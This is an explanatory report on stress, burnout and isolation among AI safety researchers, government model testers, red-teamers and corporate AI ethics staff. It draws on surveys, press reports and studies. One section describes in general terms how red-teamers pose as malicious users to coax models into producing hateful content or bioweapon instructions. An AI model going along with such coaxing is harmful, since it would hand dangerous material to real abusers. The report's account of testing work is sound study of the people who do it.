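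The survey is also biased in the other direction because, like the summit survey, it probably missed people who had already left the field, as well as anyone on sick leave. This particularly affects the finding about clinical disorders, since people who have one are more likely to be in those groups.

Greenberg gave no separate figures for AI safety, so the overall figures could overstate or understate the problem there. The strain may well differ between causes. Someone who works on factory farming knows that the animals are suffering now, while an AI safety researcher worries about something that may never happen and sometimes wonders whether she is wasting her career. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these rates are high for ambitious people in their thirties.

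### Existential stakes or ordinary working conditions

The main dispute in an online discussion of the survey was about the missing comparison. One commenter doubted that working on existential risk is unusually harmful. He thought AI safety had reproduced a familiar kind of high-pressure workplace, with long hours, weak boundaries, perfectionism and competition for status. He suggested that people in the field may prefer to blame the stakes because that explanation is more flattering.

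His evidence was a list of similar rates among early-career academics that he got from a chatbot. Some of the studies on it are tiny, including one of 62 psychology students, but the large ones are more useful. In a 2020 survey by the journal *Nature* of more than 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% said they had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns. That is slightly more than the 45% in Greenberg's survey, which also counted people who had only thought about cutting back. In *Nature*'s 2019 survey of over 6,300 PhD students, 49% said their university had a culture of long hours, including sometimes working through the night.

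Academia compares least favorably on clinical symptoms. Emily Satinsky and colleagues (2021) pooled earlier studies of PhD students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression (16 studies, 23,469 students) and 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety (nine studies, 15,626 students). If very few of Greenberg's respondents had either disorder, they were doing better than the students. But he gave no percentage, and a high score on a screening questionnaire is not a diagnosis, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

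Another commenter took the comparison as evidence that AI safety work is itself a source of strain. Academics, she argued, have low pay, little job security and far too many rivals for each post. AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if its people are just as anxious and lonely, something else must be adding to their strain.

This argument depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and for many people they are not. The first commenter collected figures on this too:

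- One 2025 estimate put the staff of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. For 2026, people who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships. If each fellowship lasted three months, those places would add up to between 500 and 625 full-time workers, or about half as many as the established organisations employ.
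- Of 647 people who had completed one of nine fairly advanced fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point, and 11.1% had done another one afterwards.
- MATS, a well-known research training programme, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted 4% to 7%. About three-quarters of its fellows now continue into an extension of six to twelve months.
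- MATS followed one group of 18 people beyond the extension. Five months later, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

The last group is too small to support any general rate. Nobody has published a breakdown of AI safety researchers by type of contract, so the share with stable jobs is unknown. But someone who joins a three-month programme and then has to apply for an extension, a grant and a job goes through selection far more often than a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract. Some fellowships pay well but can still leave fellows unsure where they will work in a few months. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni remain in AI safety, and the commenter suspected that many do so by moving from one temporary position to the next.

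Greenberg's own results offer some support for the ordinary explanation. Hopelessness and the fear of death, the challenges most specific to existential risk, rank near the bottom of the table. Trouble switching off and imposter syndrome rank at the top, as they might well for lawyers or junior doctors. Rodriguez, for example, had long told herself that she found it hard to rest because her work mattered so much, but on reflection she saw that she also wanted people to admire how hard she worked and her manager to think well of her.

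But high stakes can make ordinary conditions harder to bear, because people feel guilty about taking an evening off. Reassurance may not help much. Greenberg pointed out that when a client fears that a friend dislikes him, a therapist might go over the evidence with him, which often brings relief. A person who works on existential risk has usually gone over the evidence already and is worried because of it.

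A better survey could separate the two explanations fairly easily by comparing permanent staff and short-term fellows who give similar estimates of the risk from AI. If the permanent staff were just as strained, job insecurity could not be the main cause. The survey would also have to ask academics the same questions in the same words.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that stress and dedication may have the same source, because people who believe their work is extremely important both worry more and try harder. Longer contracts and clearer limits on working hours could ease the stress without weakening anyone's reasons for doing the work, whereas employers can hardly reduce the worry by persuading staff that the work matters less.

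The post that started the discussion also reports an estimate from Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, that AI safety loses 6% to 7% of its total output to mental health problems. The model gave an 80% chance that the true figure was between about 3% and 13%. For a workforce of 1,100, a 6% to 7% loss would equal the work of about 70 people. The post's writer had asked the model for the estimate but only skimmed its reasoning. He found the conclusion fairly reasonable and guessed that the real loss was larger.

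This estimate deserves little weight because it depends on a guess. Respondents to Greenberg's survey reported whether the challenges harmed their effectiveness, but not how much output they lost. If the 52% who reported at least moderate harm each lost an eighth of their output, and nobody else lost any, the total would be 6.5%. If they each lost a quarter, it would be 13%. The survey data don't favour either guess.

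### Sick leave at the AI Security Institute

Reports from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, offer a different kind of evidence because its staff have salaries and do not have to win a new fellowship every few months. The institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has more than 100 technical staff and examines the most powerful AI models, often before companies release them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying in May to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax.

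On 22 September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that several of the institute's staff had taken sick leave because of stress. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, which summarised the report, the newspaper's sources blamed tight schedules for testing models about to be released, and alarm at how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. The sources also said that morale had fallen and that people were burning out.

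The evidence is thin, as it rests on four unnamed people, according to *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper. The summaries also differ on whether all the affected staff took leave. SBS reports that several were on sick leave and receiving counselling, whereas 이 reports that several took leave *or* received counselling, so some may have kept working. Neither SBS nor the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* includes a response from the institute.

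"Several" is also hard to interpret without knowing what is normal. Britain's Health and Safety Executive estimated that 776,000 workers in Great Britain, a little over 2% of the workforce, had work-related stress, depression or anxiety in 2023/24. At that rate, an organisation of 200 people would have four or five affected staff in a year, not all of whom would take time off. Several people on sick leave at once would probably be more than expected, but would not show that most of the institute's staff were struggling.

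Sick leave is better evidence than a survey in one respect. Marking "burnout" on a list takes a second, but in Britain an employee who is off sick for more than seven days needs a note from a doctor or another health professional. If the absences were that long, someone with medical training judged that these people were not fit for work.

The schedule is a plausible cause because the institute does not control it. An AI company chooses its launch date, and testers have less time if the model reaches them late. The institute can report a danger but has no legal power to stop the release, so the work can cause moral distress as well as exhaustion. Absences make the problem worse. Kommersant points out that there is less capacity for independent testing when experienced people are away, and presumably their colleagues have to take on more.

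Testers also learn about dangerous abilities before almost anyone else. According to SBS, a former researcher at the institute told the *Financial Times* that recent progress had especially startled specialists in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risks. Models had begun to find flaws in computer code that people had missed and to generate viruses that do not occur in nature. He thought companies were being partly reckless in how they released the technology, and said his colleagues kept asking whether anything could stop it.

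Kommersant also reports a former employee's remark that when people are convinced they are working on the most important problem in the world, the culture and management can become very stressful and at times toxic. If he is right, high stakes cause strain partly by making ordinary working conditions worse. A manager who believes a catastrophe may be close can almost always justify one more late night, and staff who share the belief will find it hard to refuse.

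An unnamed Google DeepMind employee told the *Financial Times* that making AI safer felt like an impossible task. He referred to a dispute in April over the US Defense Department's use of Google's AI models for classified work, and said that not knowing how a system will be used is itself a risk to mental health. He said many colleagues were leaving or taking sick leave, partly because they felt they were losing control and partly because they felt they were building something truly harmful. "Many" is only his impression, but a fear of having helped to cause harm is closer to moral injury than to burnout. The newspaper also counted more than a dozen senior researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind over two years while voicing concerns about safety.

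A month after the report, the British government announced another £120 million for the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes a minister who said the government's plans were needed to stay ahead of emerging threats, but it does not mention the staff. The money might help them if it pays for more testers. It will not give the institute control over launch dates, and experienced staff will have to train the new testers while the next models arrive.

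### The strain of red-teaming

Some testing work can distress people even when they have plenty of time for it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming carries its own mental health risks, and that employers should treat these as a workplace safety issue.

They compare red-teamers with content moderators, who review violent or abusive material that other people have posted online. A red-teamer has to create such material by playing a malicious user, working out what that person would want and how he would ask for it, and trying until the model produces it. To check whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, she may have to learn white supremacists' coded language and use it convincingly. Then she records what the model produced and how harmful it could be, and starts again.

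The most direct evidence comes from interviews by Zhang and colleagues, whom Pendse and colleagues cite. The red-teamers interviewed reported guilt, nightmares, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. They felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. In most occupations, doing well protects people against burnout by giving them a sense of achievement. But red-teamers succeed by thinking like abusers, and some come to wonder what that implies about them.

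Pendse and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment to explain why people might feel guilty about what they type to a machine. Mel Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience in virtual reality. Participants gave a computer-generated woman what looked like increasingly strong electric shocks whenever she answered a memory question wrongly. All 34 knew that she was not real. The 23 who could see and hear her still showed physical signs of stress, and the 11 who communicated with her only by text showed weaker signs.

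That experiment makes the reports from red-teamers more believable, but it measured stress during a single session, not nightmares months later. Pendse and colleagues' other comparisons are looser. American veterans who killed in war have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allow for how much violence each group saw, which suggests that taking part is worse than watching. But the veterans killed real people, so actors are perhaps a closer parallel. Some actors who repeatedly played depressed or dying patients for medical students began to notice similar symptoms in themselves.

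Other red-teamers seem to be fine. Anthropic measured the well-being of people who red-teamed its models and found that they felt positive about the task. The difference may come from the material, how long people do the work, or who volunteers for interviews about its effects. Interviews can establish that the harm occurs, but not how often.

The risk probably also depends on what a red-teamer is looking for. The worst accounts involve graphic violence, hatred or the sexual abuse of children. In January 2024, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote in the *Boston Globe* about an image of a severed head that they expected to remember for far too long. Someone who tries to extract a recipe for anthrax mostly reads technical text. The text itself is unlikely to give her nightmares, but she may well lie awake because the model supplied the recipe. Her strain is closer to what the former researcher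 at the institute described.

Both kinds of tester do work that has no natural end. A company can fix a flaw that a red-teamer finds, but the model has many other uses to test, and a new version will have its own flaws. Pendse and colleagues warn that this can lead to compassion fatigue, in which people in caring or protective jobs gradually lose the ability to feel for those they protect. They recommend giving each red-teamer a mix of projects, because social workers with varied caseloads seem less prone to it.

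Their other suggestions also come from related occupations. Actors use short routines after a performance to separate themselves from the character, and a red-teamer might similarly keep one user account for attacks and another for everything else. Photographers who cover wars learn to limit their total exposure to disturbing images and watch for early signs of harm, such as heavier drinking or missed deadlines. These ideas are sensible and easy to try, but success in other jobs is only indirect evidence that they would help red-teamers.

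Many red-teamers would also find it hard to get ordinary help. Some are contractors, with insecure work and no health insurance from the company whose models they test. Most have signed agreements not to disclose the flaws they find, so they cannot easily explain a bad day to a partner or a friend. Pendse and colleagues think these agreements may not cover a person's feelings about the work, and they propose that red-teamers from different companies meet to discuss those feelings.

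## Meaning and community among AI safety workers in the San Francisco Bay Area

Some red-teamers have nobody they can talk to about their work. AI safety workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the field's organisations have their offices, can have the opposite problem, because their colleagues, housemates and friends may all work on AI. Colleagues matter more in this field than in most because AI safety researchers may never meet anyone they have helped, whereas nurses and teachers regularly do. Experiments suggest that such meetings do more to keep people working than knowing that the work is important.

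### Meeting the people who benefit

The best-known of these experiments studied paid callers who asked a university's alumni for donations. Part of the money went to scholarships, but the callers had never met the students who received them. The psychologist Adam Grant and his colleagues divided 39 callers into three groups (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007, *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*). Seventeen spent five minutes reading a letter from a scholarship student about the difference the money had made to his life, then five minutes asking him about his courses and plans. Twelve read the same letter and discussed it among themselves. The other ten neither read the letter nor met the student.

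The researchers compared one week's work two weeks before the sessions with one week's work a month after them. The table gives the average per caller.

| Group | Phone time before | Phone time after | Donations before | Donations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the student | 108 minutes | 261 minutes | $186 | $503 |
| Read the letter only | 143 minutes | 147 minutes | $252 | $254 |
| Neither | 120 minutes | 179 minutes | $232 | $261 |

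Callers who met the student spent 142% more time on the phone and raised 171% more money, while those who only read his letter hardly changed. The comparison with the third group is less clear for phone time, because theirs also rose by about half, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference in donations is more convincing, since the third group raised $29 more and the callers who met the student raised $317 more.

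The groups were small, and the researchers assigned callers by shift, so some other difference between the shifts could explain part of the result. The callers who met a beneficiary also all met the same student, whom the manager called extremely kind and appreciative. Grant and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether meeting a beneficiary or meeting this particular young man had caused the effect.

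They also ran two laboratory experiments in which undergraduates edited job application letters for a student called Eric, who was secretly working with the researchers. In the first, with 30 participants, those who had chatted with Eric for about four minutes beforehand spent 31 minutes on his letters, while the others spent 24. Those who had chatted with him also felt more strongly that they were helping him, and this feeling statistically accounted for much of the difference in time.

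The second experiment is more relevant to AI safety because the researchers also varied how much the work mattered. About half of the 119 participants read that Eric needed a job to pay his rent and stay in college. The others read that he wanted extra spending money. Some people in each half also saw Eric at the door, where he neither spoke to them nor smiled. Those who had seen him and knew about his rent worked for an average of 30.5 minutes. The other three groups averaged between 25.8 and 27.0 minutes, and people who knew he needed the money but had never seen him worked the least.

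An AI safety researcher is in much the same position as that last group, because she knows the stakes are enormous but cannot meet anyone she has saved. Editing a letter for half an hour is a poor model of a career, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI safety researchers. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that reminding people of the stakes will keep them working.

Some researchers can meet people who benefit more directly from their work, such as the engineers who run their tests for dangerous behaviour or the officials who read their writing on regulation. For many others, the best evidence that their work matters is probably that colleagues they respect think so. Those colleagues therefore strongly influence whether the work feels worth doing.

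### Work as a calling

Finding work deeply meaningful also has drawbacks. In *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) studied zookeepers, who earn little and have few chances of promotion but often feel they were made for the job. They interviewed keepers in the United States, then surveyed keepers from 157 American and Canadian zoos. Keepers with a stronger sense of calling identified more with their occupation and found more meaning in it. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty and to give up pay, free time and comfort for it.

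People now often use "calling" to mean work they find fulfilling. The zookeepers' idea of a calling was closer to that of the Protestant reformers, who thought people had a duty to use their gifts. Someone with this kind of calling cannot easily decide that she has done enough.

Keepers with a stronger sense of calling also tended to earn less. In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Thompson suggested that managers may pay such people less because they know they will not quit. A survey like this cannot show that managers exploit anyone. The most devoted keepers may accept badly paid posts that others turn down, or low-paid keepers may come to see their work as a calling because they need a reason to stay.

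Low pay is less of a problem at the large AI companies than at zoos, so people in AI safety are more likely to sacrifice time and peace of mind. Guilt about time off can be worse for researchers who doubt their ability. One forum commenter described people who aren't reassured by any amount of work because they think they aren't good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Another participant worried most about people who enter the field from obligation and don't enjoy the work. They may be unhappy and do worse research, since creative work probably needs some enthusiasm.

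A sense of calling also makes people harder to manage. Zookeepers who had one held their zoos to a higher standard, and Thompson told BYU News that when such people disagree with their managers, they feel moral outrage rather than just disappointment. That could be useful at an AI company, because an employee who accepts long hours for the cause may also refuse to go along with a dangerous launch.

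### A summer at Constellation

Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, brings together people from many of the main AI safety organisations. In August 2026, a participant in a summer residency there published an account of what happens to people after they join the field. The resident wrote that in the Bay Area it is easy to work and eat lunch with AI safety people, go to an AI safety event in the evening, return to a house full of them, and spend the weekend with friends from the field.

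The resident liked much of this. Working near people who share an unusual concern makes collaboration easier and an odd career less lonely, and this closeness probably leads to a lot of valuable work. But there may be nowhere to go to get away from the subject. One participant arrived with many connections in AI safety, planning a major life change to work in it. They burned out quickly, went back towards a more conventional career, and dropped some of the AI safety work they had been doing before they came.

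Workload alone did not seem to explain it. The participant already had trouble separating work from private life, and everyone around them talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties. A senior programme manager told the resident that burnout can be high in AI safety even among people who do not work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to disengage. Difficulty switching off was the most common complaint in Greenberg's survey.

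Living among like-minded people also changes how a person thinks and behaves. A colleague of the resident was bothered to find that he had picked up other people's gestures and way of speaking, so clearly that somebody could identify who had influenced him. The resident noticed that a summer at Constellation had changed which career choices seemed reasonable. This matters if researchers rely on colleagues to tell them whether their work is worthwhile, because the opinions of ten friends who have absorbed the same assumptions are much less informative than ten independent opinions.

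Several residents were surprised by how badly some senior people managed ordinary work, leaving expectations unclear and forgetting tasks that weren't urgent. One resident suspected that a field built around very high stakes rewards people for responding to emergencies and makes routine management seem unimportant. A junior researcher may then spend a week unsure what her manager wants. People who join in mid-career are especially likely to notice, because they know how a good law firm, newsroom or security team works. They also have more to lose by moving, such as a spouse's job or a professional reputation.

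Organisations have some incentive to neglect retention. They can easily tell a funder that they trained another thirty people, but they find it harder to take credit for someone who stayed effective for five years because she had a decent manager. Yet thirty people who each leave after six months contribute fifteen years of work in total, the same as three people who stay for five years, and the thirty spend much of that time learning the job.

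The account also covers families and old friends. A mother may accept that AI is dangerous and still think her son is crazy to drop out of university over it. An old friend may respect the work but find the researcher more intense and harder to talk to. Friends and relatives aren't always right, but they knew the researcher before she joined the field and may notice changes that her newer friends miss. The resident planned to interview AI safety workers about these relationships and, where possible, to interview their friends and relatives too.

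These are one person's impressions of a single summer in an unusually intense place. The resident was not confident the problem was as large as it looked and thought other high-pressure fields might produce the same patterns. The resident also said that if ten interviews found relationships were mostly fine, that would be a reason to reconsider.

### Isolation in Australia and New Zealand

Researchers far from Berkeley can have too little company. A 2024 survey of AI safety workers in Australia and New Zealand is best known for finding that two-thirds of them often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected. Of the 37 respondents, 20 did not yet work in AI safety but hoped to. Of the 36 who answered the question on loneliness, 2 said always, 12 often, 12 sometimes, 7 rarely and 3 never. The 14 who chose "often" or "always" (39%) are more worrying than those who chose "sometimes", because many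 people in any occupation would say that they are sometimes lonely.

The respondents also gave each of 15 career obstacles a score out of 5. The lack of well-paid local jobs ranked first (3.11), the lack of mentors second (3.03), and the lack of strong local networks eighth (2.33). Some of the loneliness may therefore come from looking for scarce work without much guidance. The organiser also interviewed 35 people for about an hour each and sensed some sadness in many of the conversations. He began to explore opening shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne, which might well help but would not create many jobs.

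People in technical work rated a lack of good feedback about twice as limiting as people in governance did (2.50 against 1.23). This disadvantage of isolation has little to do with friendship. A technical researcher in Berkeley can ask somebody at the next desk whether her idea is any good, while one in Perth may have to wait for a call with a stranger. But the survey had no comparison group in the Bay Area, so it cannot show how much difference a place like Constellation makes to either feedback or loneliness.

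### The disputes over MIRI and CFAR

Some former members of Bay Area organisations have described experiences much worse than loneliness or a bad manager. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote about her time there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a non-profit that taught workshops on clearer thinking and ran some programmes to steer promising people towards MIRI.

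Taylor had turned down a better-paid job at Google because she thought MIRI's work was more important. For a time she found it great fun, and she did some of her best research there and met many of her friends through MIRI and the community around it. According to Taylor, the atmosphere changed in 2017, after the leaders of MIRI and CFAR came to expect human-level AI sooner. MIRI became very secretive and told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Such a rule would have deprived them of much of the everyday feedback that makes a shared office useful.

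People also discouraged Taylor from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that open discussion could make it arrive sooner. In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode, which involved psychedelic drugs, and believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and then had months of severe depression. She was not surprised that she had come to fear her own thoughts after more than a year among people who took seriously the idea that a blog post could destroy everything.

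Taylor knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle who had spent time in psychiatric institutions. Nobody has established how large that circle was, so we can't tell whether the number was unusual. She cautioned against blame because many people, including her, had contributed to the problems, and she thought ordinary companies often harm their employees' mental health too.

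Her post led to a long argument. A reply from MIRI's side accepted that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. Someone who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI had a very different experience but did not think this made her account false. Another participant disagreed with a few details but knew of other details that supported her general picture. One critic objected to her comparison with Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation whose former member Zoe Curzi had recently described lasting trauma. The critic said it was misleading not to state clearly that Leverage had been substantially worse. Another critic put much of the blame for what she described on outside influences that, he claimed, made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR and encouraged them to take drugs.

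Several of these accounts could be true at once, because people at the same small institute can have different projects, managers and friends. The accounts leave little doubt that Taylor suffered badly, but they do not show how much of this the institutions caused.

One commenter with long experience of CFAR concluded that a four-day workshop often helped people, but that weeks or months in workshop-like conditions risked harming them. The commenter thought people need ordinary work to test whether a new way of thinking is any good and to get back to being themselves.

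### Outside goals and long conversations

Ozy Brennan made a similar argument about a wider set of groups in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan belongs to the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and overlaps with AI safety. Brennan thinks most of the community functions well. But it has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and the most notorious has links to six violent deaths. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with various groups, including Leverage.

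The most useful question was what an ordinary day had been like. People from the troubled groups remembered discussing psychology and one another at great length, including tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign of selfishness, while people from groups that turned out well remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job or helping somebody immigrate. Even within Leverage, teams with a practical aim, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to be healthier than teams that spent hours examining their members' minds. Brennan thinks an external goal protects a group because its members either achieve it or don't, which keeps their beliefs from drifting too far from reality.

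Conflict could also be the cause of the pattern rather than the result, because people who are already in conflict have more to talk about and get less done. Ten interviews are too few to tell which explanation is right, and Brennan, who knew some of the interviewees personally, was looking largely at groups that had gone wrong. Preventing an AI catastrophe is too remote a goal to give a team much of the protection Brennan describes, so the team would need nearer goals with visible results.

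Believing that the fate of the world depends on one's work does not always end badly. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early rationalist group house. In the mornings he told himself that the future depended on his getting up and learning to program. He told Brennan that nobody can live like that forever, but that at the time it lifted his mood and got him out of bed. His housemates helped him turn his idealism into skills he could use anywhere, and he became more stable.

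Those skills mattered partly because they gave him other options. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that members of the same organisation can have very different experiences, depending largely on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave.

### The cost of leaving

Suppose two researchers at a small AI safety organisation think their manager is treating a junior colleague badly. The first rents a room from another employee, has made all her friends through work, and needs the manager's recommendation for her next grant. The second lives with a school friend and could return to her old job in computer security. If they object and it goes badly, the second may lose a job, but the first could also lose her home, most of her friends and her way back into the field. The first is much more likely to keep quiet, which may do harm because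 the organisation will not hear about a problem she is well placed to see.

A manager who also acts as a counsellor adds to the difficulty. Brennan reports that CFAR occasionally blurred the lines between course development, management and therapy. An employee who has told her manager about her worst fears may find it hard to oppose him later, even if he would never use them against her.

The Bay Area has so many AI safety organisations that a researcher can leave a bad employer without leaving the field or moving house, whereas someone in Auckland might have to do both. This makes it easier to quit without feeling that she has abandoned the cause. The advantage is smaller if her next employer is a friend of the last one, which may well happen because social and professional circles there overlap so much.

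All of this gives people a reason to keep some savings, a skill that other industries want, and a few friends outside the field. They can still have close friendships at work, which seem to be a large part of what makes the field bearable. Employers can help by keeping their staff's housing and personal counselling separate from management, and by giving junior people a mentor who has no say over their contracts.

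Old friends and relatives may also help because they are among the people an AI safety researcher hopes to protect and, unlike most of the others, she can spend time with them. An evening with them would give her a break from work, but no one has tested whether it would also motivate her the way meeting a student motivated Grant's callers.

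## Google's Ethical AI team and the limits of responsibility without authority

Close friends can make a researcher's job easier to bear, but they can't give her a say in what her employer releases. People who work on AI ethics, or "responsible AI", in technology companies have complained for years about lacking that say. They mostly study harm that AI systems already do, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, and few work on existential risk. If they burn out too, fear of catastrophe can't be the only thing that wears AI safety researchers down.

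Margaret Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team and led it with Timnit Gebru. Gebru, a computer scientist, had helped show that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Both women had left Google by the end of February 2021, and both said the company had fired them.

### How Gebru and Mitchell left

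In the autumn of 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology that later powered chatbots. It covered the models' energy use, the prejudices they pick up from their training text, and people's tendency to see meaning in any fluent output. In November, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. If Google refused, she wrote, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women in Google's AI research division and their supporters, advising them to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference.

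Google ended Gebru's employment on 2 December. Jeff Dean, who then ran the division, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Gebru's team had shared it a day before the deadline when the rules required two weeks. Gebru's colleagues said Google often approved papers at very short notice. Google said it had accepted her resignation and was ending her employment immediately because parts of her email to the group were not what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her, and MIT Technology Review's *How to survive as an AI ethicist* also uses the word "fired". Google and Gebru agree that she offered to leave later if it did not meet her conditions, and that Google chose to end the job immediately.

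Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and said that racism and sexism seemed to have played a part. She had emailed company leaders to argue that AI designers should keep the bigger picture in mind, according to VentureBeat's *Techno-utopianism in the workplace and the threat of excessive automation*. In January 2021 Google locked her account and began investigating her, and on 19 February it dismissed her. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules several times, including by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. News reports, citing an unnamed source, said she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity.

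Both accounts of Mitchell's dismissal could be accurate, since an employee can break a security rule while collecting evidence of real mistreatment. Google has not published its review, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was or whether Google would have kept a less critical employee who did the same thing.

### Burnout before the dispute

Mitchell's distress started well before Google dismissed her. She told Heikkilä (2022), in *Responsible AI has a burnout problem*, that she had been at Google for two years when she began to have regular breakdowns, which she had never experienced before. A therapist helped her see that she was burnt out, and she took medical leave because of stress. She had joined Google in late 2016, so the breakdowns probably began around the end of 2018, about two years before the argument over the paper.

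Other people in similar jobs reported the same problem. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said she had "burned out really hard at one point", according to IAPP's *Burnout high among responsible AI teams* (2022). Some companies were by then offering such staff extra pay and mental health support, but neither protects a team from layoffs. A few days later, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off nearly all of Chowdhury's team.

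### How the job wears people down

Two interview studies of day-to-day work in AI ethics found staff who were responsible for preventing harm but had little power to do it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked mainly on AI ethics or studied it, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences. One co-author worked at Google. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who had recently worked on AI ethics at eight companies.

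Responsibility is a strain even before anything goes wrong. Dave (a pseudonym) started the AI ethics work at his previous company and left because of the stress. He told Ali and colleagues that if a problem surfaced close to a launch, he would be the one to see it and would more or less have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Someone in his position has reason to keep worrying after work, which makes exhaustion more likely.

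When somebody like Dave finds a problem, he usually can't stop the launch. Another former ethics worker said that no vice-president would stand up for her team if it got in the way of somebody's product. Product teams also tended to ask for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes are hard to make and the launch is close. An ethics worker can therefore test a product well, find a real flaw and still see the product launch unchanged. In Vroom's terms, her expectancy is high because she is confident she can find flaws, but her instrumentality is low. If this happens often enough, she will feel that she is achieving little. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

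Ethics staff can't give orders, so they have to persuade each product group afresh. One told Ahlawat and colleagues, "We had no actual responsibility for any product," so the team had to find products to work on. Staff ran workshops, gave talks and built friendships with engineers, often on top of the technical work in their job descriptions. Frequent reorganisations then broke up these relationships. An intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had three managers in three months. This work is tiring, and people may well stop investing in relationships that the next reorganisation will end.

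Product teams were mostly friendly, and Ali and colleagues found that people often said they wanted to help. But that may not be enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fix needs the agreement of a product manager, an engineering lead and a vice-president, and each independently agrees 70% of the time. The fix will go ahead only about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even though each person usually agrees.

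The company's measures of success make agreement less likely. A product manager's promotion may depend on launching on time and attracting more users, and an ethics review can hurt both. The intern's job was to find evidence of real-world harm from the platform, strong enough to show that the company would lose more money by carrying on than by slowing the product down. He never saw any evidence that met this standard, so the company carried on. People who see a company publish ethical principles and then reward staff for ignoring them can easily become cynical about the principles and about their own part in promoting them.

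### When an objection fails

Widder, Zhen and colleagues give the clearest account of the effects on individuals in *It's about power* (2023). In 2022 they surveyed 115 people, mostly software engineers, about their ethical concerns at work, and interviewed 21 of them. Respondents had been programming for 17 years on average and their skills were in demand, but many still could not get their concerns resolved.

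One man, who had lost many of his belongings in a flood, worked on software that helped decide who could get flood insurance. The client wanted him to round off the coordinates of each property, which would have wrongly denied cover to some people near the edge of a flood zone. He suggested that the program answer "maybe" for these properties so that somebody could check them. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. He described anxiety, depression and a lasting cynicism, and in later jobs he tried not to get too involved so that he could leave easily if somebody asked him to do something unethical. Another interviewee spent several weeks in bed with depression after his company rejected his concerns.

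These engineers were not ethics staff, and only one of the interviewees worked for a large technology company at the time. They also volunteered for a study of ethical concerns, so their answers cannot show how common such distress is. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a 2024 survey of 421 developers, in which over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. This is a rough measure, and regret is much milder than depression, but ethics staff are clearly not the only people in the industry troubled by their work.

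### Working without authority

Some people learn to get results anyway. Kate, who had held ethics jobs at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. An engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues worried that a face-identification system would be used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too short-staffed to build it, and persuaded them to switch to software that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Others focus on teams that want their help, or warn of future regulation.

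The small successes these tactics bring probably do a lot to keep people in the job, but the tactics also limit what people can work on. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because staff can push through changes that improve quality or satisfy a regulator, but can do little about a product that is legal, profitable and harmful. Several people told Ali and colleagues about cases where they thought AI should not be used at all. That recommendation is hard to present to a product team as an improvement to its AI feature.

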